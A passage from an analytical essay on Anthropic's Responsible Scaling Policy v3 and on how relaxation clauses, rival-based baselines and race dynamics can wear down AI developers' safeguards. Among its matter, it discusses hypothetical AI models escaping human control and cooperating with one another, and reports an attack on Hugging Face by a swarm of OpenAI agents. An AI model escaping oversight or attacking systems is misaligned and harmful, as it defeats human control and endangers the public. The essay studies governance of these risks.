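Anthropic might also use some other measure to decide whether its lead is significant. If it decided that a six-month lead was too small to be significant, it could end the delay at once, even if it defined "soon" as three months. The policy gives no figure for "significant" or "soon".

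### What Anthropic still owes in the gap

Anthropic's unilateral plans continue even when neither duty to delay applies. For highly capable models, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and search for weaknesses in its safeguards. It also plans to publish Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months and have at least one outside expert body review them. The company had launched the security projects by April 2026, according to its record of changes to the policy.

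These plans fall well short of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the danger that the model itself has harmful goals. Anthropic has promised to do research, monitor its work and publish reports, but not to succeed in making that argument. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

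Anthropic may also pause when nothing obliges it to. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. Version 3.0 did not include that sentence. Anthropic said in April that it had always been free to pause and had only made this clearer. By including the sentence, Anthropic signals to the public that it takes the option seriously, but it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

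A further check applies when Anthropic uses its rivals to justify going ahead. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk in deciding to proceed, Anthropic must cover four additional subjects in its Risk Report:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how much those comparisons influenced its assessment of the risk
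- what benefits, if any, would come from keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then inform the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic would then need the consent of people who do not run the company day to day before acting on an argument such as "our rival will release a similar model anyway". OpenAI's relaxation clause does not require an outside body to agree.

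But the check depends on the reason Anthropic gives for a release. Executives would not need this approval if they justified the release by its benefits or concluded that the absolute risk was not high. They would also have to decide when a partial reliance on marginal risk became a major one. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule, in which the Board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, whatever the executives' reasons.

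### Who might steal the model

Anthropic's security recommendations concern a different group, possible thieves who don't follow the rules. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the strongest plausible attacker who is not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

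A developer inside the regime that stole a model would have to protect it much as its owner did, so the theft would add less danger than theft by an outsider, who could remove the safeguards and use the model for weapons. If a regime covers every American developer but no foreign government, the strongest outsider may be a foreign intelligence service, and every member would need very expensive security. If all the major governments joined, the strongest outsider might be a criminal group, and cheaper security could be enough.

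The recommended level of security therefore rises if outsiders are careless or hostile, whereas under Appendix A a competitor's carelessness can remove a duty to delay. The recommendation will probably mean Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. The earlier policy required Anthropic to meet it once its models could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Since version 3.0, that requirement has been only a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

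### The argument for version 3

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society comes from all developers together, so each developer's caution does little good unless others are cautious too. If careful companies paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on advanced models and to influence policy, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic thinks this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

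That argument explains why the gap exists. Anthropic thinks that pausing alone could do harm when some competitors are careful and one is not. But the gap also includes cases that the argument doesn't cover. A careless competitor six months behind is not setting the pace, yet it can cancel Anthropic's duty if "soon" means a year. A competitor that keeps excellent safeguards secret can cancel it too, although it poses no such threat.

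Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a post in his own name. Williams and Freund report one of his main points, that the old policy gave Anthropic a bad incentive. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements for the most advanced models in time without a pause that might last years. He thought it better to set ambitious but achievable goals and describe the remaining risk honestly.

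He also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade others to follow. He argued that some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist to politicians who did not share its fears. A company that is winning a race may be better placed to propose stopping it. He accepted that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust anyone to define them in advance.

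Karnofsky described Appendix A as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, not a solution to the coordination problem, and thought it would do little good or harm as written. A stronger promise, such as pausing unless Anthropic had evidence about its competitors' conduct, might force the company into a damaging delay that nobody thought wise. He still expected the commitments to have some effect if every relevant company approached them as Anthropic did, because each would then have a reason to show the others that it was being careful.

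This is a reasonable objection to an automatic pause, but a weaker one to defining "soon" or to committing to something less than a pause when most competitors are careful and one is not. For example, Anthropic could match the careful competitors' safeguards as far as possible without falling behind the careless one. The duty to adopt a better safeguard at comparable cost already requires some of this.

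### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3.0. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and might have prompted regulators to act. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, which might have helped solve the collective action problem. They doubt that a company would achieve the same effect by reporting high risk and releasing the model anyway.

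They became more favourable after studying the policy in detail. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old relaxation clause had made all its commitments conditional in principle. If Anthropic had kept both the promise and the clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic openly admit it would not act alone and provide more information about its models, including those it uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

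The sharpest dispute was over what Anthropic had originally promised. Critics argued that its employees had presented the policy as a binding promise to stop if its models became too dangerous, and that some people had chosen jobs or given support because of it. If the company could drop the promise when it became hard to keep, they said, it had never been a commitment. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that his earlier writing had allowed for exceptions when others raced ahead. He accepted that the original policy had sounded too much like a unilateral promise. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

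The clause in the 2024 and 2025 versions partly supports Karnofsky, because anyone who read it could see that another developer's conduct might lead Anthropic to lower its safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote to a rule about changing the policy, while the opening summary described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the 2023 version, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, so a reader who relied on that version had good reason to think that an ordinary competitor's carelessness would not release Anthropic from its promise.

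Other critics questioned the distinction between careful and careless developers, which the collective-action argument depends on. They pointed out that a company is careful because of what it does, so one that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless rival is no longer careful. Keeping it at the frontier is then worth less than the argument assumes. Anthropic's best answer is that it keeps its existing safeguards and promises more research and reporting than before. The strength of that answer depends on how much those measures reduce the risk from a highly capable model, which Anthropic does not claim to know.

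Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 as a reason to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their models. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky had already said that sufficient regulation did not look likely, which disappointed him. Anthropic considers outside governance of all relevant frontier developers probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice. Third parties would then decide which developers had to show that their systems were safe and whether their arguments were good enough. Anthropic would no longer have to decide who its competitors were or whether one of them was careful.

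## When the least careful developer sets the floor

A developer that has promised nothing can lower other companies' safeguards, but only under certain rules. A small model shows which ones. It puts every developer's safeguards on a single scale from 0 (none at all) to 10. Firm i stands at level sᵢ, and each rival j in its reference class R stands at level sⱼ. If one careless rival is enough to trigger the firm's relaxation clause, the firm may fall to the lowest level in R. If it has also promised to stay more protective than that rival, it must stop a margin m above it:

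lowest level allowed = min(sᵢ, m + min sⱼ)

The inner minimum is taken over all rivals in R. The outer minimum is needed because a relaxation clause never makes a firm raise its safeguards, so a firm already below the lowest rival level plus the margin stays where it is.

A company can have excellent filters and poorly guarded model weights, so real safeguards do not fit on one scale, and it is hard to say what staying "more protective" than that company would mean. Representing safeguards with a single number ignores this problem in order to isolate the effect of choosing different rivals.

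### An invented example

Three American labs, A, B and C, have each published a framework with a relaxation clause and a margin of 1. (They are not the companies in the earlier examples.) A stands at 8, B at 7 and C at 6. D, a foreign developer, stands at 3, and E, which releases its models with open weights, stands at 1. Neither has made any promises. For now, we assume that every lab with a clause uses it as far as it can.

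If the clauses count only domestic labs, A's least careful rival is C, so A may fall to 7. C is also B's least careful rival, but B is already at 7. C can't fall, because both its rivals are more careful. The three labs end at 7, 7 and 6.

If the clauses also count D, each lab may fall to 3 plus the margin, so all three end at 4. If they count E as well, all three end at 2. A then gives up six of its eight levels because of one developer, which may have few users and a much weaker model.

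The margin makes little difference to how far the labs fall, since without it they would end at 3 or 1. Even with the margin, a clause like OpenAI's would not require the labs to restore what they had dropped if D later improved to 6, so D's lowest level could keep setting their floor.

Suppose instead that A has a matching duty. Its unilateral plan sets its safeguards at 5, and it must raise them to 6 if all its rivals have reached 6. B and C have both done so, so A's floor is 6 if only domestic labs count. If D also counts, the condition is not met and A's floor returns to 5. It does not fall to D's level of 3, because the duty depends only on whether D has reached 6. Counting E as well makes no difference, since D already keeps the condition from being met.

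A matching duty therefore limits the damage a very careless rival can do, but a slightly careless rival can do just as much. D would cancel A's duty even at a level of 5.9. Under the relaxation clause, a rival at 5.9 would only let A and B fall to 6.9, and C would stay at 6. A also depends heavily on its unilateral plan. If that plan were at 2, counting D would put A's floor below D's level.

### Changing the rule

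A capability filter can remove an outsider from the calculation. Suppose the relaxation clauses count only rivals whose best model is less than a year behind the leader's. If E is two years behind and D is nine months behind, only D counts, and the labs end at 4. If D is instead 14 months behind, neither counts, and the labs end at 7, 7 and 6.

Holden Karnofsky proposed a different filter before he worked on Anthropic's current policy. The discussion below his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes an earlier article in which he suggested that companies include an "escape clause" in their first commitments. The clause would apply if a developer that was not following similar commitments was close to building more capable models than the company's own. D would never trigger this clause while it stayed nine months behind, however dangerous its models became. Under a filter with a fixed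 level of capability, like OpenAI's, D and E would both pass eventually. Karnofsky's clause would rarely apply, but when it did, the company could stop following its commitments altogether.

Another option is a quorum, which lets a lab lower its safeguards only when several rivals have weaker ones. If the clause requires three, a lab may fall to the level of its third least careful rival, plus the margin. A's third least careful rival is C at 6, after E at 1 and D at 3, so A may fall to 7, while B and C stay where they are. The labs end at the same levels as if they had ignored D and E. The quorum protects them only while careless developers are few. Another outsider at 2 would complete it, and all three labs could then fall to 4.

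A fixed minimum stops the fall no matter which rivals count. With a minimum of 5, the labs end at 5 whether they count D or E. The outsider can still cause a fall, but its level no longer determines where the fall stops. Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons works this way. Williams and Freund list it among the company's unilateral commitments.

| Relaxation clause with a margin of 1 | A | B | C |
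|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Counts domestic labs only | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Counts D as well | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Counts D and E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counts D and E, but a filter removes E | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Counts D and E, but requires three careless rivals | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Counts D and E, with a fixed minimum of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Other dangerous industries have fixed numerical safety minimums. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. These limits stay the same even if another company has a worse record. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower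 its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

AI developers mostly lack numbers of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues explain that frameworks usually use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. A fixed minimum in AI is therefore usually a list of safety measures. The danger can grow while the list stays the same, because a filter that was adequate for this year's model may leave much more risk with next year's.

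Companies could also tie their safeguards to the industry as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) suggests that developers promise to be as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make the comparison possible. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It does not define the baseline, and the definition matters a great deal:

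- If the baseline is the level of the least careful developer, it is 1 in the example.
- If it is the median of all five developers, it is 6. The labs could all move to 6, and the median would still be 6.
- If it is the average, it is 5 at first. But once the three labs have moved to 5, the average is only 3.8, because D and E have not moved. If the labs keep following the average down, they approach 2, which is the average of D and E.

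Outsiders can't lower a median standard as long as careful developers are in the majority. An average standard would eventually bring the labs down to the outsiders' level.

### When an outsider sets the floor

Under a relaxation clause, an outsider such as D or E sets everyone's floor if all of these conditions hold:

- The reference class includes the outsider.
- One careless rival is enough.
- The outsider's models pass the capability filter, if there is one.
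- No fixed minimum lies above the outsider's level plus the margin.
- The firms use the permission.

If a firm's matching duty applies only when every rival is careful, one careless outsider can cancel it, provided that outsider counts as a rival and passes the filter. The minimum is then whatever the firm's unilateral plan requires.

Anyone can check most of these conditions by reading a company's policy. Whether a firm would use the permission depends on its incentives, which researchers have studied with simple games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race devised by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. The race ends after a number of rounds that the players don't know, and the company in front wins a prize. Each company also earns a payoff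 in every round:

| Company's choice | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

In this game, a company gains 1.4 from an Unsafe choice whatever its rival does. The only drawback is that each Unsafe choice raises the company's own risk of a setback. The company therefore has a reason to be careless even if its rival is careful. A careless rival gives it another reason, because a company that stays safe falls behind.

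People respond to that pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took their opponent's previous choice into account and those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. If companies behave the same way, a lab that is falling behind is the most likely to use a relaxation clause. But companies have boards, regulators and reputations, which may make them more cautious than people playing a game.

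The race devised by Domingos and Han also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to rivals, because a setback in it hurts only the company that took the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that share this danger. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its models, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than full-speed development. When the leading model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends on how far the leading model is ahead of safety research, and a second dangerous model behind it adds no risk.

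Two firms level with each other must weigh faster growth against this risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that their profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and by 8% a year if they kept pace with safety research. Racing adds 12 percentage points of growth a year, so both firms do better at the safe pace if racing carries a disaster rate above 12% a year. In general, if safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed, both firms do better at the safe pace when the disaster rate exceeds (1 − g) times the growth rate of profits in a race.

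That doesn't guarantee they will choose the safe pace, because each might gain by breaking away from the other. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is also easier to sustain if safety research is faster and if firms care more about future profits. It is harder if firms can hide their most capable models, since a firm could then build a large lead before its rival responded.

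In the equilibrium with restraint, a firm that is behind develops at full speed. The leader still pauses once its model is a certain distance ahead of safety research, because going faster would endanger its own profits. It waits until either the research or its rival catches up. So even without any promise, a careless developer that is well behind need not make the leader careless.

This result depends on the assumption that only the leading model is dangerous. This is more plausible for loss of control over the most advanced systems than for biological weapons, where an older model without safeguards may still be dangerous. Also, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper choose how fast to develop models, whereas a relaxation clause may concern a filter that a company could remove without developing anything new.

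### Whether relaxing leaves total risk unchanged

Both OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one depend on the idea that relaxing can add little to the total risk. That is uncertain even for misuse, and Williams and colleagues find it less plausible for other kinds of harm.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model without safeguards. Suppose E has 1 million users and A has 100 million, and that a model's advice seriously injures 10 users per million each year without a filter and 1 per million with one. While A keeps its filter, 110 people are injured each year: 10 of E's users and 100 of A's. If A drops its filter because E has none, the total rises to 1,010. A's filter is just as useful to A's users whether or not E has one. Williams and colleagues think the same may be true of safeguards against structural risks, which come from the way AI changes the institutions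 and incentives around it.

A second careless developer can almost double the risk of losing control of an AI model. Suppose D's model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and A's model would have the same chance if A relaxed its safeguards. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. With ten such models, the chance is about 9.6%. In the earlier forum example, a third developer added less than 3 percentage points, but only because the chance of catastrophe was already 86.4%. The risk a company adds looks smallest when the danger is already extreme, which is a poor reason for the company to relax its safeguards.

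The risks may not be independent, because developers use similar methods. If the same hidden flaw would make both D's and A's models escape, and nothing else would, the total risk would stay at 1%. Two escapes could also do more harm than one. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might make each other's behaviour worse, or become harder to control by exchanging code and strategies.

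*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats loss of control differently from misuse. It recommends measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and contrasts this with new dangers, such as AI that acts against its developers. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so a developer can ask how many more its model would cause. There were no escaped AI models then, so the natural starting point for that risk is zero. A developer that starts from a rival's dangerous model instead treats a risk that the industry created as part of the background.

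### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could lower standards across the industry, even if every company judged its marginal risk correctly. One is a sudden drop, in which a single developer abandons its safeguards and others quickly lower theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the example, A falls from 8 to 4 as soon as it counts D.

Misjudging a rival's safeguards could make a sudden fall much deeper. If the labs judge D correctly, they stop at 4 however often they apply their clauses, because D does not move. But suppose A and B are each other's only rivals, both stand at 7, and each underestimates the other's safeguards by 2. A thinks B is at 5, so it drops to 6. B then thinks A is at 4, so it drops to 5. A now thinks B is at 3 and drops to 4. After every step, the company that just moved believes it is one level more protective than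 its rival, when it is actually one level less protective. The fall continues until someone corrects the mistake or a fixed minimum stops it.

In general, the margin prevents this spiral only if it is at least as large as the error. Secrecy makes errors in this direction likely, and Williams and colleagues add that companies may overrate their own measures and underrate their rivals'.

Expectations can have a similar effect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies took account of the systems they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it thought the others would. Suppose A and B both stand at 7, and each expects the other to fall to 3. Each drops to 4 in advance, then sees its rival at 4, close to what it predicted. If both had waited, neither would have moved. A clause that covers rivals only "on track" to pass a threshold, as Anthropic's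 did in 2025, carries this risk.

Standards can also erode gradually, through many small increases in risk that each look acceptable. This can happen when developers compare a new model with the most dangerous ones already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, calls this using a post-AI baseline, as opposed to a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI. A developer that uses a post-AI baseline in effect counts every developer in the world as a rival and lets the least careful one determine the baseline.

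In another invented example, each of the five developers releases one model. An attacker has a 1% chance of building a weapon without AI, and each new model raises that chance by 0.8 percentage points. Every developer considers a model acceptable if it adds less than 1 point to the baseline.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Added to a post-AI baseline | Added to a pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
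| A's model | 1.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| D's model | 2.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| B's model | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| E's model | 4.2% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| C's model | 5.0% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points |

With a post-AI baseline, all five models pass even though the attacker's chance has increased fivefold, whereas only A's passes with a pre-AI baseline. The 1-point limit restricts the size of each step, but not how many steps there are or how quickly they follow. A single developer could also add 4 points by releasing five slightly better models in turn, though it could not do so with one release.

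A limit expressed as a percentage of existing risk would be even weaker. A's model increases the risk by 80%, but C's increases it by only 19%, because the risk was already higher when C released its model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a similar reason, noting that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

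The workshop paper recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The example shows why the last of these would be hard. If attackers use the best model available, withdrawing any of the first four models changes nothing once C's is out, and withdrawing C's only lowers the chance to 4.2%. The developers would have to act together to get back to 1%, and E could not recall its weights.

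The Frontier Model Forum recognises the same problem, which it calls "risk creep". It says an irresponsible developer might release a dangerous model without considering the effect on others and so shift the baseline for everyone. But it also says that fixed baselines have a weakness, because the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for instance, a developer comparing a new model with a 2023 baseline would blame the model for some of the extra danger that the cheaper equipment caused. A developer could avoid this by updating everything in the baseline except the AI models.

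### The case for relaxing, and the replies

Companies have better reasons for relaxation clauses than saving money. A filter that turns away honest biologists does some harm, with no benefit if every attacker already has an equally good model without a filter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts similar reasoning for open-weight models. It considers the added risk minimal if a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain, and it recommends lighter measures for models well below the frontier. Williams and colleagues note similar reasoning in biology, where the added risk from one more laboratory working with a virus may seem fairly low if several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and Williams and colleagues saw nothing comparable for frontier AI.

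But the open-weight framework also reports that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models, so developers often lack the evidence to claim that theirs adds little risk. A comparison at release also can't show how much harm people might do with the model later.

Competition is another reason to relax commitments, and Anthropic made a similar argument for version 3 of its policy. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies may be unable to sustain a fixed standard unless the whole industry adopts one. A company that can't keep a strict promise may abandon it entirely or never make it. On this view, a clause that lets a company publicly reduce its commitments within limits is better than a stricter promise that fails.

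The marginal-risk and competition arguments support counting different rivals. The marginal-risk argument is that A's safeguard is pointless because attackers have an alternative, so the relevant rivals are those whose models attackers can get, even if those rivals have no customers. The competition argument is that the safeguard puts A at too great a disadvantage, so the relevant rivals are those that could take A's customers or its lead. E may give every attacker an unguarded model without taking any of A's business, while D may take many of A's customers with a closed model that attackers find hard to use. A clause that counts both D and E lets A rely on whichever argument suits it. If the clause required both arguments to hold for the same rival, it would apply much less often.

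Safeguards may also hurt a company's competitiveness less than it fears. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff. Companies with strong safeguards are better prepared for future regulation and can have more influence over how governments write it. These advantages are hard to weigh against the competitive harm from a particular safeguard, but a company that ignores them will relax its safeguards too readily.

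A company that relaxes its safeguards may also be legally liable. Williams and colleagues compare it to one of five asbestos mining companies that employed the same worker, who later developed cancer. Exposure at any two of the mines would have been enough to cause the cancer, so each company could say that he would have become ill without its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable for failing to protect him. An AI company's defence might be particularly weak if it had recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and then removed it because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues did not carry out a full legal analysis.

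Relaxation clauses might also deter carelessness. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. Similarly, C would have less to gain by lowering its safeguards if it knew that A and B would lower theirs in response. This works only if C benefits from the others' restraint and has not yet given up its own. D and E already stand at 3 and 1 and have never promised anything better. If A responds to them by falling to 4 or 2, it carries out a threat that has already failed, and A's users and the public bear the risk. Deterrence is therefore a reason to count developers that have made similar promises and could still break them, which in the example means the domestic labs.

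## Counting only domestic frontier labs

Apart from deterrence, an American lab has a practical reason to count only other American labs: there are few of them. Suppose each of company A's rivals independently has a 90% chance of being careful. Suppose also that A has either a matching duty that applies only if all of them are careful, or a relaxation clause that any one careless rival can trigger.

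| Rivals that count | Chance that A's matching duty applies | Chance that a rival triggers A's relaxation clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 19 | 14% | 86% |

Real developers influence one another, so the chances are not independent. But a longer list still gives A more excuses.

Domestic frontier labs also have models of similar capability, so A rarely has to decide whether a rival's model is strong enough to matter. One government can impose the same rule on all of them. A can also observe domestic labs more easily than foreign ones, because domestic labs publish frameworks and outside evaluators could work inside each of them.

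The class could be smaller still, with only two companies, each of which would need to watch only one rival. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier. If their unreleased models frighten them, he wrote, they can slow down without anyone's permission and without policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also sees two dominant American companies and doubts that others will catch up.

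### Whose participation Amodei's plan needs

Sacks was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research. A swarm of OpenAI agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and he worried that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps, and each needs a different group to take part.

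| Step | What happens | Whose participation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get lasting, employee-like access to a company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments | One company at a time |
| Democratic coordination | Companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government support for some measures |
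| Global coordination | Governments try to reach agreements that they can verify | The United States, other democracies and authoritarian states |

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. A rival's refusal would not release Anthropic from that commitment.

The second step depends on a wider group of companies than domestic labs. The group would include Mistral if its models reached the frontier, but not DeepSeek, however capable its models became. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei used a narrower group. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that the most effective method is regulation of "all US frontier AI companies", since it also covers those that will not cooperate voluntarily. Such a law would solve the problem of domestic labs that refuse to take part. But laws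 take time, so Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

The third step extends the plan to foreign companies. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), its purpose is to keep those in China and elsewhere from speeding up while American ones hold back. China's Foreign Ministry responded by accusing the plan's supporters of fearmongering.

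### How other labs responded

Altman replied the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He was following Anthropic's example, but he did not make the promise conditional on Anthropic keeping its own or on any third company joining in. The promise is therefore not strictly a matching duty, and it still applies if a rival is careless.

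The two companies may not have fully kept their promises. By late November, thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were giving evaluators access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against misuse, but much less against a model that escapes during development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary. If Anthropic had promised to slow down only when all five leading American labs did, his position alone could have blocked the slowdown.

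In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies supporting the plan had named a future model it would delay. Anthropic has since done so. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic did not wait for a rival to do the same.

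Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, which is an objection to a pause that excludes them. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if every developer in the world stopped. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, a condition that depends on Anthropic's own judgement rather than on what its rivals do. As thezvi complains, Amodei has not made clear whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties, so nobody can tell which rivals would have to stop before Anthropic did.

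### The employees' letter and the White House Accord

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a campaign that began among the labs' employees. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. thezvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*.

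The letter describes the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, which is the problem reciprocal commitments try to solve. It asks only for the means to coordinate later, so its signatories did not promise to slow down, whether or not their rivals did. The rivals it considers are international. The Dossier objected that the United States could not verify an agreement with China, so only the United States would slow down.

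The government's own initiative was domestic. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of control:

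- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord applies these principles to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but only six companies signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models, did not sign, and neither did any developer with a foreign parent. Nvidia signed, although it is mainly a chip company. Zuckerberg nevertheless described the group as "the leaders of every major American lab".

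Unlike in a reciprocal commitment, each of the six companies accepts the Accord's controls for itself, "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so Meta could not cite a lapse at xAI as grounds for dismissing its auditor. The promises themselves are the weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. Two signatories could both comply with very different safeguards. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could later give them something definite to match under a reciprocal commitment. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI.

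### Where the law draws the line

Laws can define a class of frontier developers without naming them. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it counts as "large" and must publish a framework. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same two thresholds.

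Anthropic supported both laws and a similar transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315, but no longer considers transparency enough. In June 2026 it proposed stricter federal rules, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the spending test would include well-funded laboratories that sell nothing.

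Three invented developers, none of them with a wealthy parent company, show how much the choice of line matters.

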